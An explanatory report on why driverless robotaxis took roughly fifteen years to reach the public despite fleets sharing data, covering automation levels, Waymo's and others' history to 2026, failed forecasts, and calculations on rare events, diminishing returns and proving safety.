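# Why Robotaxis Took Fifteen Years Although Their Cars Share What They Learn

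## What a robotaxi is, and why shared data was expected to speed its learning

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver in it. The passenger orders the car and gives a destination, and software does all the driving. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo, one of the main robotaxi companies. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's cars had covered more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, meaning miles on public roads with no human in the car able to take over.

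All the cars in a robotaxi fleet can run the same software. What one car encounters on the road can help train the next version, which the company can then install in every car. Human drivers can't share experience this way, and in the mid-2010s executives, officials and researchers expected this sharing to make robotaxis learn quickly. Driverless service still took roughly fifteen years to reach the public at scale after Google began work on self-driving cars.

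### Robotaxis and driver assistance

Many cars on sale can steer, brake and keep their distance for long stretches, but they are not robotaxis because a human still has to watch the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that American regulators follow, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Only Levels 2 and 4 matter much here. At Level 2, the system does part of the driving while a human watches the road and does the rest. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving and watching, but only in certain places and conditions. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride". SAE International's summary chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021),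 gives a local driverless taxi as an example of Level 4.

A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can have features at several levels. It also depends on the role the designers gave the human, regardless of what the human actually does. Someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver. Tesla sells a package called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which Wikipedia's *Tesla Autopilot* classes as Level 2. Miles driven with it are not driverless, however well it drives, because a person in the front seat must catch its mistakes.

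A Level 4 system is designed to drive itself only within its operating domain, which is a set of places, roads, speeds and weather conditions. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather.

Before a company empties the driver's seat, it tests with a safety driver, who watches the system from inside the car and takes over when needed. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the state motor vehicle department's new rules, expects this person to monitor the surroundings, the car's responses and the automated system's behaviour all at once. California long required companies to report disengagements, moments when a test car's self-driving system switches off or its safety driver overrides it. The text of the old rule, California Code of Regulations'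 *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered only failures of the technology and takeovers that safety required. But when the department dropped the requirement, it said the rule had also brought in reports of precautionary and routine handovers, and judged that the reports had given no meaningful insight into safety.

Once the safety driver has gone, the car still does the driving, but remote staff can supply information or suggest a path when its software has low confidence in what to do. This is called remote assistance. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) contrasts it with remote driving, in which a distant human takes over all the driving, and which the SAE standard does not treat as automated driving.

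### The parts of a driving system

Waymo's robotaxis sense their surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras detect signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures the shape of the surroundings with laser light, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The cars also carry detailed maps, which Waymo uses so that the onboard computer can focus processing on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

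The car's software then does three jobs. Perception turns the sensor readings into objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates what each object will do next. Planning chooses the car's own path. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) gives the example of a ball rolling into the street. Perception has to find the ball, prediction has to allow for a child running after it, and planning has to slow the car down before any child is visible.

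The driving policy is the software that turns what the car senses into steering, braking and acceleration. It can be a collection of separate programs or one large learned model, and developers increasingly favour the second. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo relied on many specialised models in its early days, including one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. Waymo has since merged them into fewer, larger models, but not into a single opaque one. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that still produces explicit objects and road layouts, so that a separate layer of software in the car can check each proposed path.

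Engineers train a policy in two main ways. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning, it drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Waymo says it relied heavily on data from good manual driving in the past, and that its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in its manual data.

### The learning loop

Suppose a vehicle cuts across three lanes of a freeway in front of a robotaxi, and the robotaxi brakes later than it should have. Its sensors record the scene and the car's response, but that record is stored among exabytes of data from uneventful driving. Waymo finds such records using an automated system called the Critic, which flags poor driving, and feedback from riders and communities. Other software then labels each object in the record. Engineers generate a better response to the same event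 and train the driving policy on it.

The new version must now pass release validation, the testing that software must complete before it drives without a human. A simple test replays the recording and compares the new policy's choices with it, but the recorded traffic cannot react. If the new policy brakes early, the car behind carries on as it did in the recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next, so the simulated car behind brakes as well, or fails to. Waymo runs its fixes through closed-loop tests and releases the new version only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. The last step is to send the update to every car.

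According to Fehrenbacher, Tesla's loop in 2015 was much the same. Its cars uploaded data over an always-on wireless connection, and Tesla trained its algorithms on that data, tested them and put them into upcoming software.

A bigger fleet speeds up some of these steps more than others. Twice as many cars record twice as many miles in a week, and if they drive the same sort of roads, they should meet any given rare event about twice as often. This is important because of the long tail, the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead, where the lane may look clear but the car should turn round. Selecting and labelling data takes more work as the fleet grows, though automation can do much of the extra work. A company trains, validates and approves each version once, whether ten cars supplied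 the data or ten thousand. At the final step, a bigger fleet means that more cars benefit from an update, but it doesn't make the next update arrive any sooner.

A large fleet can help with some parts of validation. In testimony to a US House subcommittee, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Kalra (2017), a researcher at the nonprofit research organisation RAND, described the "shadow mode" that Tesla had announced. The software makes decisions while a human drives, but the car doesn't act on them, and engineers compare them with what the human did. A whole fleet might do in weeks or months what would take a small test fleet decades. Kalra also called the method unproven and noted that it may be unavailable to developers with no human-driven cars on the road. California's current rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen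 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars, which a larger fleet will finish sooner. They also require a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe, which developers have to write however many cars they run.

### The argument for fast learning

In October 2015, when Tesla switched on its Autopilot driver assistance, chief executive Elon Musk told reporters that "when one car learns something, they all learn it." Evo's *Tesla launches Autopilot function, won't build 'boring autonomous pods'* explained that a Tesla parked in a garage would benefit as much as one on the motorway. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) credited automated cars with a "learning advantage over humans", because a human driver may repeat mistakes that millions have made before,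 while an automated car can draw on the experience of thousands of others. Waymo (2024) still wrote that its models can learn and improve with every mile its cars drive.

Early mileage figures gave the idea some support. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, by Kalra's figures. In May 2016 the head of Tesla's Autopilot programme said the company was collecting about a million miles of data every ten hours, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Director Makes Several Interesting Comments* (2016). Stanford CIS's *Musk Says Tesla's New Autopilot Could Have Saved Driver* gave a lower estimate of 1.5 million miles a day from at least 90,000 cars. On either figure, Tesla gathered more miles in a day than Google had in six years, though Tesla's cars had a human at the wheel and a much simpler set of sensors.

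Set out as steps, the argument runs:

1. A company can record each car's experience.
2. It can merge the records into pooled fleet data, meaning driving records from all of its vehicles, used together to improve one driving policy.
3. One driving policy can absorb what the merged records contain.
4. The company can copy the improved policy to every car at almost no cost.
5. Therefore a fleet of N cars learns about N times as fast as one car.

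A thousand cars that shared their data would gain as much experience in a year as one car would in a thousand years. When a person makes a mistake on the road, Kalra told the subcommittee, typically only that person can learn from it. Driving lessons and traffic law pass on a little of what others have learned, but each new driver starts nearly from the beginning. Humans do have far more driving experience in total. Americans drive nearly 8 billion miles a day, so all of Waymo's driverless miles up to August 2026 equal a little over half an hour of the country's driving. Even the combined mileage of every self-driving car in the United States did not come close to what humans drove in a single day, according to Texas A&M (2018).

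Some policy research of the time assumed that the cars would improve quickly. In one scenario, RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) assumed that cars would go on sale in 2020, when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and would be about 90 percent safer by 2035. It estimated that this would save 1.1 million lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 if regulators held the cars back until 2040. Because the rate of improvement was an assumption, the estimate is not evidence that fleets learn quickly.

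Each premise needs different evidence. Testing the first requires knowing what a driving log leaves out. When a human drives or takes over, the log records how the human handled the situation, not what the software would have done. Waymo argues that people unconsciously smooth over novel situations, which come to light only when the car drives on its own. The company has an interest in making this argument because it has driverless miles and most of its rivals don't. Incident reports can be used to check this claim, because they show which failures appeared only after the safety driver had left.

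Merging what cars have learned is easiest when the cars are alike. Waymo's driving policy takes lidar data as input, which a 2015 Tesla, with one forward camera, a radar and twelve short-range sensors, could not supply. In later testimony published by RAND, Kalra noted that differences in design may limit what one developer can learn from another's data. A single company could face a milder form of the problem when it changes its vehicle or enters a city with unfamiliar roads. The amount of work it has to redo would indicate how serious the problem is.

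The third premise seems more plausible for recent software than for older software. If a dozen specialised programs share the driving, a recording of an unusual pedestrian may improve only the pedestrian detector. Large learned models can learn more from such data. Waymo's Vanhoucke reports in the slides *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* that performance rises with model size and data once the architecture is good. Model size is limited in practice, because the largest models are too big to run in a car and Waymo has to train smaller ones to reproduce what they do. The most direct evidence on this premise comes from experiments that train the same policy on more and more data and then test it in closed loop.

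Copying a policy to other cars is easy. Press accounts of the Autopilot launch disagreed about whether improvements had to wait for a new software release. Fox Business reported in *Tesla Motors, Inc. Flexes Fleet Learning Technology and Over-The-Air Updates* that they would not need new software versions, and that Musk believed drivers would notice a difference each week. Fehrenbacher wrote that the data went through training and testing before it reached a later release. Kalra lists upgrades in December 2015 and August 2016, which fits Fehrenbacher's account better. Release histories and recalls can show how long a company takes to decide that a policy is fit to copy, and what happens when it copies a fault.

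Even if all four premises hold, they only give a fleet N times the records. The fleet learns N times as fast only if it learns about as much from each further mile as from the one before, which is a question for both theory and measurement. Progress was already hard to measure in 2017. Google's test cars had gone from about one disengagement every 600 miles in late 2014 to one every 2,800 a year later, and Kalra cited this as an example of improvement already taking place. But Kalra cautioned in a footnote to the same testimony that disengagements are hard to use as a measure of safety, because it is unclear what standard of risk the test drivers apply, or whether they all apply the same one.

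## The record from 2004 to 2026: dates, software and forecasts

Fleet learning requires both a fleet of cars and a driving policy that can learn from the data they record. Developers lacked one or the other for much of the time between the first desert race in 2004 and the end of 2026.

### Demonstrations, 2004 to 2016

In March 2004, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles across the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. It offered $1 million to the first team to finish within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, but according to DARPA (2014), none finished, and the best got 7.5 miles. DARPA held a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles of desert. Five vehicles finished, one of them outside the time limit, and all but one of the 23 finalists went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. Stanford University's car,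 Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging about 19 miles an hour.

That is a large improvement for eighteen months, and none of it came from a fleet. Each team built and programmed one or two vehicles of its own.

The third contest, the Urban Challenge, took place in November 2007 on a mock city course in Victorville, California. The vehicles had to obey traffic law, merge into moving traffic and take their turn at intersections. NREC's *Urban Challenge*, a page from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics engineering centre, gives the course length as 60 miles. Six of the eleven teams finished. According to DARPA, Boss, an SUV that Carnegie Mellon built with General Motors, came first in just over four hours, which works out at an average of less than 15 miles an hour. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or working traffic lights.

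Google began its project in early 2009 and recruited leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, including Chris Urmson, who had been technical leader on Boss. One of the project's two goals was to drive more than 100,000 miles autonomously on public roads, according to X, the Google research lab that housed it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, set the other goal. They chose ten difficult 100-mile routes in California and asked the engineers to get a car through each one without a human taking over. The team finished its first route by December 2009 and the last about nine months later, as Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) recounts.

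Within two years of starting, Google had cars that could drive 100 miles through the Bay Area or around Lake Tahoe without help. Completing a route takes only one successful run, though, so this did not show that the cars were reliable enough for the taxi service people expected soon afterwards. If a car needs help once every 100 miles on average, and the failures come at random, it will still complete a given 100-mile route without help on about 37 percent of attempts. A team could therefore complete all ten routes by trying each one repeatedly, but a taxi with the same failure rate would need help nearly every day. Waymo made a similar point when it released its footage of the routes in 2020, writing that demonstration videos are fun to make and that the real challenge is scaling up to millions of safe rides.

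In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, from a park to a doctor's office. The car was a Firefly, a small Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo's timeline lists this as the world's first fully self-driving ride on public roads. The ride was still a demonstration with an invited passenger.

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. By then its prototypes had driven for the equivalent of 300 years, according to Waymo (2016). A human learner becomes a passable driver in well under a year, but Waymo did not yet have a service to offer even though its cars had pooled all that experience.

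### Services, 2017 to 2026

Waymo invited residents of the Phoenix area to try its cars in 2017 and launched a commercial service there, Waymo One, in December 2018. Most of those cars still carried a safety driver. Around the same time, the company's vehicles passed 10 million miles on public roads in 25 US cities, along with seven billion miles in simulation, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to anyone with its app, within a limited area of the Phoenix suburbs. This was the first robotaxi service open to the general public. Waymo's whole fleet then had about 600 vehicles.

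The next city was San Francisco, where Waymo competed with Cruise, which General Motors owned. Waymo let selected residents ride with a safety driver on board in 2021, and began driverless rides in 2022, first for employees and then for chosen members of the public. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026), a roboticist who formerly directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, credits Cruise with the first regular service in the downtown of a major city. He reports that GM suspended operations in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and disbanded the service in December 2024.

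The authorities' order covered only Cruise, and Waymo kept driving. But for a few months Cruise's failure looked like a failure of the whole idea. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as vindicated now that the authorities had ordered the robotaxis off the streets. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco that June and in Los Angeles in November.

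Waymo's fleet barely grew between 2020 and June 2024, when a recall of its software covered 672 cars. The company said it had 1,500 cars in May 2025, and an August 2025 estimate that Brooks reproduces adds up to 1,836. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates for September 2026, which total at least 3,600. The table compares the August 2025 and September 2026 estimates for twelve of Waymo's metropolitan areas.

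| Area | Cars, August 2025 | Cars, September 2026 | Service area, September 2026 (square miles, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 800 | over 1,200 | 330 |
| Los Angeles | 500 | over 900 | 120 |
| Phoenix | 400 | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | 100 | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | 36 | over 200 | 100 |
| Miami | none | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | none | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | none | 100 | 50 |
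| Orlando | none | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | none | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | none | dozens | 60 |
| Denver | none | dozens | 60 |

These are outsiders' estimates, since Waymo doesn't publish fleet sizes by city. If they are roughly right, about two thirds of the added cars went to the five places Waymo already served.

Counts of Waymo's cities vary slightly with the definition. When Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September 2026, Compton (2026) counted 14 cities in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, while Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas. By 20 October, Waymo had 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). A week later, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company was adding nearly 250 square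 miles within a week. For comparison, the largest paid driverless service area in the world in May 2023 was Waymo's 180 square miles in Phoenix.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Nearly half the miles its cars drove had no passenger in them. The company's total passed 300 million autonomous miles in October, according to Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026). Waymo reached its first million driverless miles only in January 2023, so more than 99 percent of its driverless miles date from the last four years of a project that is nearly eighteen years old.

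Waymo pulled its cars back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, according to Brooks's mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

No other American service is close to this size. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs vehicles without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026 its rides were free and open only to people who had applied, and in mid-2026 Brooks still did not consider the San Francisco service really available to the public. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front seat. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that all of Tesla's taxis had a human on board or following in a chase car. A Tesla with an employee inside who can take over is not a robotaxi as this report uses the word, but one with only a chase car behind it is harder to classify.

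The other large robotaxi services are in China. Baidu's Apollo Go began selling driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, less than two years after Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix. In late 2025 it reported a peak of more than 250,000 driverless rides in a week. Since a second company in another country took about as long, the wait probably had causes beyond Google's own choices.

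### How long the wait was

The fifteen years run from early 2009, when Google started its self-driving car project, to June 2024, when anyone in San Francisco could order a robotaxi. Other start and end points are just as defensible and give anywhere from 7 to 23 years.

| Years from... | to the Austin ride (October 2015) | to public service in Phoenix (October 2020) | to San Francisco opening to all (June 2024) | to 15 metropolitan areas (October 2026) |
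|---|---|---|---|---|
| First DARPA race (March 2004) | 12 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| Urban Challenge (November 2007) | 8 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| Google's project (early 2009) | 7 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

The choice of end point matters because each one tests something different. The Austin ride showed that a car could make one trip alone. Phoenix showed that a company was willing to let strangers ride without a driver day after day, though on wide suburban roads in a dry climate. San Francisco added hills, fog, dense traffic and many pedestrians. Even the latest column is well short of general availability. Waymo has about 4,000 cars in a country with more than 280 million registered vehicles, and most Americans live outside its service areas.

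Brooks would put the end point later still, because he thinks the promised technology has not arrived. He argues that in 2018 "self-driving" meant a car that needed no human input at all. Waymo's cars can call on remote staff for guidance. He reports a belief that this happens every few miles, though the companies don't publish the figure. His definition is fair to much of the publicity of the time, but it is stricter than the SAE standard, which allows remote assistance. The Phoenix service of 2020 counts as self-driving by that standard.

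### How much of the software could learn

The dates show when companies had fleets, but whether those fleets could have learned in the way Musk described in 2015 depends on what was inside the cars.

Self-driving cars used machine learning from the beginning. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) report in *Stanley* that the car of that name, the 2005 winner, relied mostly on machine learning and probabilistic reasoning. It used learning largely for perception, such as working out which ground was safe to drive on. Stanley had no traffic to deal with, so it had few decisions to make beyond steering and speed.

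Boss had to make many more decisions, and its engineers wrote the logic for them by hand. *Autonomous driving in urban environments*, the team's main paper, describes a planner with three layers. The first chose which streets to take. The second decided when to change lanes or pass a slow vehicle, whose turn it was at an intersection, and how to recover from errors. The third chose the car's movements so that it avoided obstacles while making progress. *Street smarts for Boss* describes the second layer in more detail.

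Experience changes software of this kind only when an engineer rewrites its rules. At a four-way stop, for example, the program notes which cars arrived first, waits for them to go, and then goes. If another driver hesitates and waves the robot through, the program may wait forever. A thousand recordings of hesitant drivers will help an engineer notice the problem, write a better rule and test it. A bigger fleet produces more recordings, and soon there are more than anyone can deal with.

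Perception changed first. From about 2012, deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, became much better than older methods at recognising objects in images. Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's head of engineering, told Google's developer conference in May 2018 that work with Google's AI researchers had cut the error rate of Waymo's pedestrian detector a hundredfold within months. That is the company's own figure for one component, but it illustrates what pooled data could do by then. Hand-written rules still partly determined what the car did after detecting a pedestrian.

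Machine learning took longer to become useful for driving decisions, although the idea predates the DARPA races. In 1989 ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon system, steered a van with a small neural network trained on road images. It followed the road but did not respond to other traffic.

The clearest dated evidence from a robotaxi company is *ChauffeurNet*, which the Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale published in December 2018. They trained a network to choose the car's path by imitating about 30 million examples of human driving. Its inputs were the objects and roads that the perception software had already identified, so it didn't have to learn to identify them itself. Imitation alone was not good enough, even with that many examples. The researchers had to add artificial examples in which the car had strayed from its path, and to penalise collisions and driving off the road during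 training. The improved network could drive a real car on a test track. Waymo's cars on public roads at the time used a planner that combined machine learning with explicit reasoning.

The 30 million examples in the training set came from about 60 days of continuous driving. At 30 miles an hour, that is some 43,000 miles, at a time when Waymo's cars had just passed 10 million miles. The researchers therefore needed a better way of learning from the data they had, rather than a larger fleet. Their fix was to invent situations that good human drivers rarely get into.

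Tesla put a largely learned policy into customers' cars in early 2024. Version 12 of its driver-assistance software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a single neural network trained on video clips. In October 2024, Waymo researchers published EMMA, an experimental model built on Google's Gemini. Training it to plan a path, detect objects and map the road together improved its performance on each task. But EMMA could handle only a few camera frames at a time, took no lidar or radar data, and needed a lot of computing power, so Waymo could not simply install it in its taxis.

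A largely learned driving policy that pooled data could improve as a whole first ran on a test track in 2018. By early 2024 at the latest, such a policy was driving cars on public roads with a human supervising. The date for driverless cars is less certain because Waymo merged its specialised models gradually. It falls between the hybrid planner of 2018 and the large learned model the company described in December 2025.

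From 2009 until at least 2018, more driving could improve a robotaxi's perception fairly directly, but engineers had to work much of what it could teach about driving decisions into the software themselves. The slow progress of those years is therefore weak evidence against fleet learning, since the software that made those decisions could not yet learn in the way the argument requires. Waymo's rapid growth since 2024 does not prove that fleet learning finally worked either, because the company was also buying more cars and raising more money, and already had years of driverless operation behind it.

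### Forecasts and what happened

Many forecasts from this period look more or less accurate depending on whether they were about a demonstration, a first service or wide availability, and the forecasters often didn't say which.

In September 2012, when California's governor signed the state's self-driving car law at Google's headquarters, Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Waymo began giving rides to Phoenix residents in 2017, with safety drivers on board, so on a generous reading Brin was right. If he meant a driverless service open to the public, it arrived three years after his deadline in Phoenix and nearly seven years after it in San Francisco.

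Chris Urmson, who led Google's project for several years, gave a more personal deadline in a talk in March 2015. Urmson's eldest son was 11 and would be old enough for a driving licence in about four and a half years, in late 2019, and the team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. The first public driverless service opened about a year after that date, but only in a small part of greater Phoenix. In 2016, Urmson told an audience in Austin that the technology might take three years or thirty, and that the answer was a bit of both because some places would get it much sooner than others. This was among the better forecasts of the time. The first service took slightly longer than three years, and thirty may yet prove about right for the hardest places.

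In his best-known forecast, Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2020 it had none. According to Brooks, Tesla's Austin service started in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat. That October, Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 by the end of the year, but by November the plan was to double the fleet to about 60.

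Waymo was too optimistic about scale as well. In March 2018 it announced with Jaguar that they would build up to 20,000 cars for its service in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. Seven years later it had 1,500 Jaguars and was fitting out another 2,000 with the manufacturer Magna, but it had stopped taking new deliveries from Jaguar. Waymo now aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited by Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. This plan may be more realistic than the 2018 one because the driverless service already exists, but the fleet would still have to grow fivefold in 14 months.

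Brooks keeps a chart of twenty forecasts that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none of those has come true, even late. His standard is demanding, for the reasons given above. Someone who accepts remote assistance might judge a few of them more leniently, but could hardly count most of them as correct.

Brooks made his own forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year, so they are best read as claims about how slow progress would be. They can fail only if something happens before that year, which makes them easier to get right than they look. A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" counts as a success even if the event never happens.

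On that test the record is good but not perfect. Brooks expected a restricted taxi service in a major US city, with marked pick-up points and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2021. Waymo opened slightly sooner, in October 2020, though its service was in the suburbs and relied on remote staff. He expected service in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and it came in 2026. His clearest miss was expecting a service that can pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city no earlier than 2032. In his January 2025 comments he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years ahead of his date. He added that it had humans in the loop and was less flexible than an ordinary taxi about where it stopped. Those limitations are real, but a passenger in 2018 would surely have recognised the service as the one he was forecasting.

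His remaining near-term forecast is that such services will not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In the mid-2026 update Brooks declared it correct eighteen months early, and he loosened the definition to allow remote assistance. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then quintuple in 2027. But by October Waymo had tripled, to 15 metropolitan areas. To reach 50 by the end of 2027, it would have to slightly more than triple again. It would need fewer new areas if one counts by city limits, since greater Phoenix alone includes several of the 100 biggest cities. Waymo is preparing to enter another dozen cities, so Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

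## What theory says a larger fleet can and cannot speed up

Until at least 2018, robotaxi software could learn little about driving decisions directly from a fleet's recordings. But even if Google had started with a fully learned driving policy, a larger fleet would have sped up some parts of the work much more than others, and a few short calculations show which.

### Meeting rare events

In a hypothetical example, a dangerous situation arises once every 10 million miles on average. A taxi that drives 50,000 miles a year would encounter it once every 200 years on average. A fleet of 500 such taxis would drive 25 million miles a year and encounter it an average of 2.5 times. Five million private cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would cover 50 billion miles and encounter it an average of 5,000 times.

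The argument for fast learning holds in full for finding rare events, but the early companies had few cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts Google's test fleet at 55 vehicles. Those cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. If an event happens at random, on average once every 10 million miles, there was only about a 12 percent chance that any of them had met it. At 10 million miles, which Waymo passed in 2018, the chance was 63 percent. The 200 million driverless miles that Waymo had by August 2026 would include about 20 such events.

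The long tail makes this harder. If it contains a thousand situations, each as rare as the first, a taxi meets one of them every 10,000 miles, or five times a year. After a year, the 500 taxis would still not have met about 80 of the thousand, while the private cars would have met every one thousands of times.

### Diminishing returns

Meeting a situation ten times as often doesn't usually make a policy ten times better at it. In many statistical guarantees, the error falls with the square root of the amount of data, so a policy needs a hundred times the data to fail a tenth as often. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a guarantee for imitation learning with a term of this kind. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, under other assumptions, the error of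 a policy that copies an expert can fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, so ten times the data is enough.

To show how much this matters, the table gives the time 500 taxis would take to collect enough data to improve a hypothetical policy. That policy fails once every 10,000 miles after training on 1 million miles of data.

| Miles between failures | Data needed, square-root rule | Time for 500 taxis | Data needed, direct proportion | Time for 500 taxis |
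|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million miles | 2 weeks | 1 million miles | 2 weeks |
| 100,000 | 100 million miles | 4 years | 10 million miles | 5 months |
| 1 million | 10 billion miles | 400 years | 100 million miles | 4 years |

Five million private cars would collect even the 10 billion miles in about ten weeks. Only experiments can show which rule, if either, real driving policies follow.

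A large fleet keeps its advantage despite diminishing returns. Under either rule, N cars collect any given amount of data in 1/N of the time, and reach any given failure rate that much sooner if data is the only constraint. But under the square-root rule, a hundred cars end the year with a policy that fails a tenth as often as one car's would, rather than a hundredth as often. Improvement also slows if the fleet stays the same size. A fleet that reaches some failure rate after one year halves it by the end of the fourth year and halves it again only by the end of the sixteenth. To keep improving at a steady pace, a company has to keep multiplying its cars or learn more from each mile.

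More data also can't remove all of the error. The guarantee from Ross and colleagues includes the error of the best policy that the chosen kind of model can represent. Foster and colleagues mostly set this error aside by assuming that the model can represent the expert exactly, which is a generous assumption for a model small enough to run in a car. Sensors impose another limit, because no amount of driving will teach a policy to avoid an object that its sensors can't detect.

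### Steps that take as long for any fleet

Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs 12 months to turn one round of experience into a new release, and spends 3 of them collecting data. With an infinitely large fleet, it would collect the data instantly, but the other 9 months of work would remain. It would therefore complete only a third more rounds in the same time.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If collection takes a fraction p of the cycle and the fleet grows N times, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − p + p/N). If p is a quarter, ten times as many cars give a factor of 1.29, and a million times as many give only 1.33. But if collection takes nine of the twelve months, a big enough fleet can speed up the cycle nearly fourfold.

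Collection therefore limited progress more in the early years, when a few dozen cars might take years to encounter a rare event. As a fleet grows, labelling, training and release validation take up a larger share of the cycle. A company can shorten those steps with automation and more computers, or work on several releases at once. Overlapping releases makes updates more frequent but doesn't shorten the time between recording a failure and fixing it.

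### Proving that the car is safe

Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 0.0000000109.

Suppose a robotaxi is exactly this dangerous. It gets through one mile without a death with probability R = 1 − F, and through n miles with probability R^n. To be 95 percent confident that the car is no worse than a human, the company must drive far enough that a car this dangerous would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

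R^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years, and the 500 illustrative taxis would take 11.

Even a robotaxi half as deadly as a human driver would probably fail this test, since it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22 percent chance of none. Once deaths occur, the company needs many more miles to demonstrate its cars' safety. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars 20 percent safer than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that they were safer at all.

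A large fleet helps a lot here, but only if its cars drive themselves. Five million private cars would cover 275 million miles in two days. But if a human is ready to catch the system's mistakes, those miles measure the combined performance of the human and the system.

The calculation also requires R to stay the same for all 275 million miles, but a software update can change R. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore treats test miles as evidence only about the software version that drove them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that testing must start again after a change to a single line of planning code, because the change may have introduced a new failure. This weakness is real, although they had a reason to stress it, since they worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems,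 and were promoting formal safety rules as an alternative to counting miles.

Learning quickly conflicts with proving safety, because the more often a company improves its software, the less direct evidence it has about the version now on the road. A company that releases one version a year needs 5,500 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, to give every version its 275 million miles. If it releases one a month, it needs 66,000. Waymo had fewer than 5,500 in October 2026.

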